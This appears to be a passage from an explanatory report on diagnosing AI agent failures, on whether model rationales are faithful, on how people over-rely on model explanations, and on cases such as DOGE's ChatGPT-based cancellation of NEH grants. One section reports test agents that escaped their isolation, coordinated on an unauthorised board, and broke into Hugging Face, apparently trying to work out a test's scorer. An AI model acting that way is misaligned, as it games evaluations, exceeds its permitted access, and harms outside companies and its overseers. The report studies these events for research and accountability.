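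Giving partial credit can make a model seem better at identifying faulty agents than it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) re-examined Aegis, a benchmark in which several agents can be at fault. With partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, while a program that blamed every agent in every run scored 49.2%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the program scored 1.5%.

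### Results from 2026

Step accuracy has risen a good deal since the first tests. *DeFA* (2026) reports 52.7% on Who&When with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The method divides a run into segments, then maps which steps used information from earlier ones and how an error could have spread along those links. Without these two maps, the same model reached 36.4%. With them, the correct step was on the final list of candidates in 83.2% of runs, but the model picked it in only about 63% of those runs.

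Other benchmarks give lower figures. On TraceElephant, the best method, which could re-run the system to test possible faults, averaged 66.7% for the agent and 33.3% for the step. Without re-runs, it scored 65.9% and 30.3%. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which uses long runs, reports 56.0% for the agent and 28.0% for the step in a study of 200 runs. These differences reflect the models, the length of the runs and the labelling rules as well as the methods, so they don't show which method is best.

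Having the judge reason more can also help. In TRAIL, OpenAI's o3 located 33.1% of errors at its low reasoning setting and 53.5% at its high one. This result is about the judge's own reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the failed agent's reasoning is worth keeping.

### Removing the reasoning text

Xu and Gao tested whether an agent's reasoning text helps judges find an error in its run. They used 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that moves household objects in a text game. Each run has 30 steps, one of which contains a planted error, such as picking up a CD when the task calls for a phone. Three judges received each run both with and without the reasoning text, and nothing else differed between the two versions.

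| Judge | Step accuracy with reasoning text | Without it | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 15.1% | 43.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 15.1% | 42.1 |
| o3 | 56.3% | 10.6% | 45.7 |

With the reasoning text, the judges found the faulty step about four to five times as often. This exaggerates the gain a company could expect, because of how the benchmark's errors were planted. An instruction was added to the agent's prompt at one step, and the agent then wrote reasoning that contained the mistake. In one run, for example, it declared a book ready to be placed before it had found the book. A simple word-counting classifier that read the reasoning of one step at a time, with no access to the task or the other steps, found the faulty step in all 311 runs. Without the reasoning, it found the faulty step in 21.2% of runs.

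Planting the errors left a second clue, because the reasoning text stopped right after the error in all but one of these runs. A program could therefore find the error by choosing the last step with any reasoning. The three judges seem to have used what the reasoning contained about the task rather than this shortcut. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step changed their accuracy by less than two points.

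Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels learned to rely on the lack of reasoning in later steps. They scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original runs, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points once those steps contained reasoning. A debugger trained on planted faults could easily fail to find faults that occur naturally.

Reasoning text may matter less in other systems. In smolagents, another set of runs with planted errors, the word-counting classifier found 95.2% of faulty steps from the reasoning alone, but it still found 72.1% from everything else. Natural errors also look different from planted ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes the two, a similar classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Judges can evidently find natural errors that are hard to detect from wording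 alone. Measuring how much of that success depends on reasoning text would require running the removal test on natural failures, and Xu and Gao ran it only on ALFAgent.

The archived email is a harder case than the book, because a judge looking for a false statement in the agent's reasoning would find none. The agent wrote "Unknown sender. Wants money, sets a deadline, mentions court", all of which was true as far as it could tell.

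Chen and colleagues removed a different part of the record, the text that each agent received, and kept the agents' outputs. Step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%, and to 17% when they also removed the description of the system. Agent accuracy fell from 66% to 54%. They conclude that recording the exact context of each call matters more than whether reasoning text appears in the transcript. Their experiment supports the claim that context matters, but it can't show that context matters more than reasoning text because they didn't also test removing the reasoning text. The larger loss in ALFAgent doesn't show which matters more either, because the two studies involve different systems and different kinds of error.

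All of these tests measure whether a model names the right step. None of them measures how much faster an engineer would repair the fault with the reasons available.

### Checking a diagnosis by re-running it

An annotator who blames a step for a failed run is judging that the run would have succeeded if that step had been correct. The only way to confirm this is to correct the step, let the agent continue, and see whether the outcome changes. *CatchBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem by planting faults and using their locations as labels, so nobody has to judge where the fault is. But knowing the location doesn't prove that the fault made the run fail, because the agent might have failed anyway.

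Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score judges by re-running. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they pay refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged goods. The test uses 62 failures with an average of 66 steps, and proceeds as follows:

1. The judge reads the whole run, learns that it failed, and names one step and one replacement action.
2. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step and carries out the replacement.
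3. The original agent continues from there five times.
4. As a control, the software repeats this with the agent's original action at the same step.
5. The score is the share of successes after the replacement minus the share after the original action.

The control matters because agents sometimes recover on a second try. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the control, they could have wrongly credited a judge with those successes.

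The best of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points. No difference between the models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

In one run of 44 steps, the agent sent a customer an inadequate email about compensation. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the run then succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one in five for the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose step 42 and changed the amount of a refund. All five attempts then failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund. An annotation-based score that allowed an error of one step would have counted this diagnosis as correct.

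Canale and Soulis also scored the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure but eighth on repairs, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.43. Agreement with other models thus only weakly predicts whether a correction works, though each model's rank is uncertain.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the corrected step was the original cause. In the ten-step example, making the checker open the email at step 7 could correct the result even though the trouble began at step 2. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead has the same model choose its action at a step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This shows how much the outcome depended on that step without requiring a proposed correction, but neither method shows why the agent acted as it did.

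A model that can explain a failure also can't always prevent it. Canale and Soulis had some of the models watch the same runs as they unfolded, with one chance to replace an action before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points at explaining failures and 30.6 at preventing them. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, and the agent could still make its mistake afterward. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between the two scores.

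### People who read a model's reasons

Unlike these judges, the manager who reads a stored rationale sees a label and a reason and must decide whether to accept the label. Hong and Roth's volunteers became more confident when they read explanations, but hardly more accurate.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people classified reviews as positive or negative and answered law-school admission questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. The help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

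Overall accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose the manager reviews 100 labels, of which 90 are right. Without rationales, she accepts 85 of the right labels and 5 of the wrong ones, so 90 of her decisions are correct. With rationales, she accepts 89 of the right labels and 8 of the wrong ones, so 91 are correct. Her accuracy rises slightly even though she accepts three more wrong labels, and these are the errors that matter for a system that archives complaints.

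A plausible rationale can have this effect because it gives the reader a case for the label before she has formed her own view. It also draws her attention to the details that fit the label. After reading that the email "uses threats and a deadline to extract money", the manager will notice the email's threat and deadline. She is less likely to notice the customer's mention of two earlier complaints, which a scammer would have little reason to include.

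In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked eighty crowdworkers to judge whether factual claims were true, using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages found by a search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate. The people with explanations were faster, but they tended to follow an explanation even when it was wrong. Giving people both explanations and passages was no better than giving them passages alone.

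Researchers have tried several formats that might reduce this reliance. Si and colleagues had the model argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. Readers then followed wrong answers less often, although they did no better overall than people using the search results. The structured record for the archived email lacks this balance because its "alternative" field, "threatens a lawsuit but names no contract", is mostly an argument against the label "legal".

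Stated uncertainty helped in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with a simulated AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. The benefit presumably depends on the model expressing doubt mainly when it is wrong, and the record for the archived email showed little doubt, with a confidence of 0.90.

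In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and sources in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A source helps because the reader can compare it with the answer. A quotation from the email gives the manager less to check. The customer did write the words about court, and they are as consistent with a genuine complaint as with a scam. The failed customer search would be more useful to her, because she can look up the order number herself.

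The participants in these studies judged single answers and had no execution log. An engineer who can check a rationale against the search results and the instructions may be harder to mislead, if she takes the time to do so.

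## What courts and investigators learned from recorded reasons

Courts can check a model's stated reasons more thoroughly than most managers can, because they can order an organisation to hand over its records and require its staff to testify under oath. In 2026 a US court published its findings from such evidence about a set of research grants. Officials had stored more than a thousand one-sentence reasons from ChatGPT for those grants.

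### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds scholars, museums and libraries. In early April 2025, officials cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (7 May 2026) describes how they chose which grants to cancel. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two staff members at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), ran the process. President Trump had set up DOGE to cut spending, and had also ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

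NEH staff had rated the grants for their connection with DEI. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He took each project's short description from a spreadsheet and gave it to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a reply of under 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No", followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. The replies went into the lists of grants to cancel, in a column headed "DEI Rationale".

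Rogelberg (2026) reports in the Fortune article *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* that ChatGPT analysed 1,163 grants and flagged 1,057 of them, or 91%. Only 42 grants were kept, so at least 64 of the 106 that got a "no" also lost their funding. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that DOGE's criterion had widened from DEI to anything that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, so a "no" in the spreadsheet doesn't explain what happened to a grant.

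People ran this process, not an unattended agent. Fox wrote the prompt, he and Cavanaugh settled the lists, and Fox sent the termination notices. But they seem to have added little judgement of their own to ChatGPT's answers. The government couldn't name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for flagging it.

### What the reasons exposed

The High Point Museum in North Carolina had a $349,000 grant to replace its ageing heating and air-conditioning system. ChatGPT flagged the grant, and the stored reason was that better preservation conditions fitted the goal of "providing greater access to diverse audiences". (At about 155 characters, the reply also exceeded the prompt's limit.) The museum had already begun the work when it lost the grant, and its director told Rogelberg that the museum recovered about 70% of the money.

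Other stored reasons were just as strained:

| Project | Reason stored with the "yes" | Connection with DEI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary about a massacre of Black Americans in Colfax, Louisiana | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" | The subject is a minority group |
| New pavilion at a whaling museum | It would be an "inclusive and impactful experience" | The word "inclusive" |
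| Restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period | Only that it concerns a culture |
| Edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" | None |
| History of plastics in American cities | The plastics industry influenced local officials | None |

No single definition of DEI would cover all five. If any project about a culture or a period of history counts as DEI, then so does almost everything the NEH funds, which fits a rate of 91%. Someone with only the labels would have noticed the high rate but not that the criterion changed from row to row, which a reader of the reasons can see within a few minutes.

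The recorded reasons also made inconsistencies easier to find. Rogelberg counted 11 grants for new heating and cooling equipment, of which ChatGPT flagged two. Its reason for flagging one was about diverse audiences, and its reason for the other, a grant to the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, was about environmental sustainability. It answered "no" for the remaining nine, though new equipment presumably protects their collections just as well.

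These nine are also some evidence in ChatGPT's favour. It flagged 18% of the heating projects but 91% of all projects, so it usually treated heating as unrelated to DEI. The court's examples don't show this because McMahon chose many of them to illustrate how incoherent the classifications were.

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, noticed the bad reasons before any court did, although he had not been told that ChatGPT wrote them. After receiving the lists, he wrote to Fox on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling grants whose stated reason showed no DEI component. In the experiments on human readers, explanations often made people accept wrong answers, but those explanations were mostly plausible. The reasons McDonald questioned were poor enough for a reader who knew the field to recognise that they were bad. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, so it made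 no difference to the grants.

### What produced each "yes"

None of this shows why ChatGPT flagged the High Point Museum. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so the sentence about diverse audiences can't have led to the "yes". A phrase in the description may have tipped the decision, or "yes" and "no" may have been about equally likely, so that another run could have given a different answer. Either reason could also explain why ChatGPT flagged two museums and not the other nine.

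McMahon suggests a third possibility, that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. She presents this as a guess, and its plausibility depends on how Fox used the software. If he sent many descriptions in one conversation, the model received its earlier answers along with each new description, and a run of "yes" answers could easily have made the next one more likely. If he started a new conversation for each description, with no memory of the others, the model had no repeated requests to infer anything from. The wording of the question could still have made "yes" more likely, because even a slight connection would satisfy "relate at all".

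An engineer could test all of this by replaying the classification. She would send the museum's description 20 times in separate conversations, 20 times after a series of flagged projects, and 20 times with "relate at all to" changed to "have as its main purpose". Swapping sentences between the High Point description and one of the nine unflagged ones would show whether a particular phrase mattered. The spreadsheet preserves the descriptions and the prompt, but the engineer would also need the original conversations and the model version, which the product name "ChatGPT" doesn't specify.

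Fox had also used a much cruder method. He searched the descriptions for a list of words, including "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". This is hard to defend as a way of judging scholarship, but its results are easy to explain, because anyone can check which of the listed words appear in a flagged project's description. ChatGPT's reasons are more fluent, but it is less certain that they describe what caused its classifications.

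### How a stored reason became evidence

The court held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalising viewpoints and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It also held that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. The stored reasons mattered most to the equal protection ruling. McMahon writes that in hundreds of cases the reason makes clear that ChatGPT flagged a grant solely because it involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait.

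This goes further than the evidence allows if it is read as a claim about how ChatGPT works. A reason that mentions Black history doesn't prove that Black history caused the "yes", just as a rationale about threats doesn't prove that threats caused the spam label. The ruling doesn't depend on that claim, though, because people had adopted the reasons as their own. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about the Colfax documentary because the film was "focused on a singular race". His list of search words and the outcomes also suggested that a project's focus on race affected the decisions. The grants that survived included projects on Victorian poets and a German philosopher, but apparently none on Indigenous Americans.

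The government argued that any viewpoint-based classification was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and acted on the answers. She also wrote that it didn't matter whether the classifications were coherent. A more accurate classifier would have led to the same ruling, since it would have applied the same unlawful criterion more consistently.

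The plaintiffs obtained the spreadsheet only after a dispute over the record. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. In December 2025 the court found that this record contained no explanation, written at the time, of how the grants had been selected. It ordered the government to supply the rest, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents. US courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it had when it acted, not by reasons constructed later. That rule is much older than language models, but it guards against a problem that also arises when a model's decision is explained after the fact.

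The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The plaintiffs have also appealed, over closed NEH offices and programmes. Meanwhile, the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the agency has begun to restore the grants. An appeals court could overturn the legal conclusions, but it is less likely to change the account of the prompt and the replies, because the government admitted most of it.

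### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In another 2026 case, the agents did act on their own decisions. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

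The two companies had different halves of the record. The victim of an intrusion can log activity on its own machines, such as which accounts someone used, which files they opened and when, and use this to reconstruct much of what happened. It can't log what the intruder wrote to itself beforehand, and the same actions might come from a thief, a vandal or a program trying to pass a test.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' part in the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face could hardly have learned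 this from its own logs.

METR says only that this "seemed" to be the main motive, and describes its investigation as brief in the title. This caution is justified because a model's reasoning text can leave out what influenced it. Agreement between the agents is also weaker evidence than usual, because they were reading each other's messages. If one agent posted an aim, hundreds of others could have repeated it without arriving at it independently.

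The logs can help test the conclusion about the agents' motive. If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, they should have looked for different material than if they wanted the answers, and they should have ignored any answers they came across. OpenAI could also repeat the test in a sealed copy of the environment and tell the agents in advance exactly how the scorer works. If curiosity about the scorer was the motive, far fewer agents should then try to break out.

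### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Investigators sometimes explain a wrong label without using the model's reasons. ProPublica, a US news organisation, did this in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). A DOGE engineer had written a program that used a language model to decide which Veterans Affairs contracts were "munchable", meaning the government could cancel them. The program flagged more than 2,000 and listed them for officials, so it was not an unattended agent.

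The reporters obtained the code and the prompts. The code passed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract to the model, which is about four pages of a 100-page contract at 2,500 characters per page. The prompts also told the model to flag services that the department's own staff could easily provide, but gave it no information about what the staff could do. The model therefore had to guess, and any reason it wrote about in-house work would also have been a guess.

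The program also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A reader can find that error by comparing the output with the contract.

In this case the useful evidence was the input and the instructions. A rationale for one of these labels might have read "administrative service, could be done in-house" and seemed sensible. It wouldn't have mentioned the missing 96 pages, because the model had no access to their contents. The code can't show why the model flagged one contract and passed another with a similar opening, but someone could start repairing the program without knowing that.

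### What affected people can demand

The grantees learned almost nothing from their letters. The version that McMahon reprints refers to the agency's "needs and priorities" and the President's agenda, but it doesn't mention DEI or ChatGPT or give any reason specific to the project. The grantees got the actual reasons through a lawsuit, which few people can afford to bring over a single decision. Some laws give people a more direct right to an explanation.

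Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that the organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly serious way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the postponement of the high-risk rules may delay its use in practice.

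A model's rationale could supply some of the main elements of a decision, but it can't describe the system's role, because the model has no information about how its output was used. The organisation has to describe that role itself. For the heating grant, it would have had to explain that the model received a short description, that nobody had defined the criterion, and that an official acted on the answer without reading the application.

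The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22 (February 2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person couldn't understand either. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

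The word "actually" excludes a rationale that is merely plausible. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is what a replay measures. "With a company address, the agent would have labelled your message 'legal' in 18 of 20 runs" comes closer to such an explanation than a paragraph about scam patterns. It is less clear whether the customer with the $240 charge could invoke the right in Europe, since a misfiled complaint may not affect someone seriously enough to qualify.

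US credit law is stricter about the content of the reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that a lender using a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if its relevance isn't clear to the applicant.

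Suppose a bank's agent refuses a loan and writes "income too low for the amount requested". The bank runs the application again, 20 times for each version:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 |
| Income raised by a quarter | 17 |
| Time in current job changed from four months to four years | 3 |

The refusal depended mainly on the applicant's short time in the job, so a notice that gave only low income as the reason would be wrong, even though the income may well be low and most applicants would accept the explanation. The notice would also mislead the applicant, who might move to a better-paid job and have to start building up time in the job again.

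| Law | What the person can demand | Would the model's rationale be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, because it can't describe the system's role |
| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Only if tests show that it is faithful and it covers how the data was used |
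| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | Only if it names the factors that decided the case and omits none of the main ones |

Under these laws, an organisation may use a model's rationale as a first draft, but it is responsible for the rationale's accuracy. The New York court likewise held the government responsible when the government tried to blame ChatGPT.

### How far case reports generalise

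One well-documented case can prove that something happens. The public spreadsheet showed that officials would cancel a grant for Roman law based on a sentence that contained no argument, which someone might reasonably have doubted before its release. Cases also provide evidence that experiments don't, such as Fox's testimony about what he thought of the reasons, or McDonald's email objecting to them.

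These three cases don't show how often such problems occur, because they came to light through a lawsuit, an attack on another company and reporters who obtained the code. An office whose model gave sensible reasons for sensible labels would rarely come to light in these ways. The 91% rate comes from one prompt and one set of grants, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT in general.

The examples within a case are also selected. Lawyers look for the most absurd reasons, and judges and journalists repeat them. Anyone can correct for that in this case, because the American Council of Learned Societies, which brought one of the two lawsuits, links to the spreadsheets that the court released (ACLS, 2026). A reader could draw 100 of the 1,057 flagged grants at random and judge whether each reason states a connection with DEI. If 40 didn't, the share for the whole list would probably be between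 30% and 50%. That estimate would be more informative than any number of selected examples like the whaling museum.

Even a perfect sample wouldn't show what difference the reasons made, because there was no comparison group of grants for which Fox received only a "yes" or "no". He and Cavanaugh set out to find grants to cancel, and they cancelled hundreds that ChatGPT hadn't flagged, so they might have cancelled the flagged ones without any reasons too.
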